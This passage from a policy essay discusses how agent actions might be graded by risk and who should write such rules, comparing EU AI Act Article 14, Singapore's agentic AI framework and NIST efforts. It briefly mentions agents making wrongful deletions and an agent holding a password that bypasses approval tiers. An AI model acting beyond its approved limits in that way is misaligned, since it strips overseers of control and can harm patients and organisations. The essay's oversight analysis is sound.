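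The organisations that deploy agents know their own backups, deadlines and patients. They also bear much of the loss when a grade is wrong. But many lack the time or skill to write good rules. PocketOS, for example, did not know what its own token could do. If every clinic writes its own list, suppliers and auditors have to learn a different one for each clinic.

Public regulators can compel people to follow a list and can take account of harm to outsiders, which a business may ignore, but they work less closely with the tools and act more slowly. The agency that writes the rules will also bring its own priorities. Notice & Comment's *Law, Discretion, and Psychedelics* describes a Seattle doctor who asked the DEA to let him give psilocybin to patients with late-stage cancer. The DEA refused, and in February 2025 an appeals court upheld the refusal under a "highly deferential" standard. The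 essay argues that courts should defer most where an agency is better able than others to judge. The DEA's expertise is in enforcement, while the FDA, the medical authority, had already designated psilocybin a breakthrough therapy. The doctor had given the DEA no evidence on safety or efficacy, so the refusal may still have been right.

In medicine, each body sets the rules it knows most about. Federal schedules set the outer limits for a drug such as morphine, state law determines whether a nurse practitioner may prescribe it, and a hospital's protocols specify who gives it, on which ward and after what checks. For agents, a regulator could set a few minimum rules for the most serious effects, developers and tool makers could supply default grades, and the clinic could adjust those for its own records. Each layer should be able to tighten the rules of the one above but not loosen them, as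 with the limits that data owners set in Millstone and colleagues' system.

Marijuana law shows that lower layers of rules may not follow the higher ones. States allowed medical use for decades while federal law banned it, and their experience eventually changed the federal position. A list for agents needs a lawful way to gather that kind of evidence at the lower layers and use it to revise the higher ones, such as supervised exceptions with a fixed end date.

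### What official texts require of agents

No regulator has yet published anything like a schedule of agent actions. Three official efforts come closest to the subject.

| | Is it binding? | What it asks for | Does it name specific actions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, for high-risk systems once it applies | People who can override, reverse or stop the system | Only one, acting on a remote biometric identification |
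| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No | Human approval at important checkpoints | Yes, as examples |
| US standards work | No | Mostly questions and proposals so far | No list |

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and to stop it safely. They must also be made aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. An agent that ranks emergency patients by urgency would be high-risk, while one that only moves appointments probably would not.

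Being able to reverse an output is different from grading actions by how reversible they are. A nurse can override a wrong urgency score, but no system design would let her take back an email that a patient's employer has already read. Article 14 requires human approval before an action only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

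These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. On that timetable, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It treats reversibility as one of the factors in an agent's risk, along with others such as access to sensitive data and whether the agent can only read or also write. It recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and its examples of irreversible actions are permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Of the three, this framework comes closest to an action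 list. Organisations can ignore it without penalty, although Singapore's laws still apply to what their agents do. Taken literally, it would also have the clinic's manager approve every appointment reminder, so users have to decide which messages need approval.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. A month earlier, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had asked for public comment on securing agents, including how well developers can undo unwanted actions. NIST has also proposed a project on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

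### Would one shared list help?

At present each supplier can define "high risk" to suit itself. A shared list would make agents comparable. If "tier 3" meant the same thing everywhere, a clinic could ask two suppliers how many tier 3 actions their agents attempt, and an insurer could set premiums based on the difference.

It would also make liability clearer. After a wrongful deletion, a court could ask whether the clinic had required the approval specified in the list. Without a list, each side would hire an expert to argue about what a careful clinic would have done. Small organisations would gain most, since they could adopt grades they could not have worked out alone.

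The main objection is that the right tier depends on context, so a list of tool names would often be wrong. A list of effects, such as "discloses a patient's health information outside the organisation", avoids part of this problem. It still needs definitions, or users will adopt the same terms but grade the same actions differently. The FDA's experience with "potential for abuse" suggests that even a specialist agency can leave its most important term undefined for half a century.

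Rigidity is a bigger risk for a legal list than for an industry one, because each change needs a procedure that opponents can delay. For example, the latest review of marijuana's classification has lasted more than four years. Review dates help only if something happens when they pass. A rule that every entry expires unless someone renews it would force a decision, though dangerous actions would have to be refused once their entries expired.

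People may also follow the list instead of thinking. The Liverpool Care Pathway did harm where staff treated it as boxes to tick. Similarly, a clinic could copy the official tiers into a policy document while its agent holds a password that bypasses them. Hospital inspectors guard against this by questioning staff about their standing orders. An inspector of agents could go further and have the clinic attempt a forbidden deletion on a dummy record to check that the gateway blocks it.
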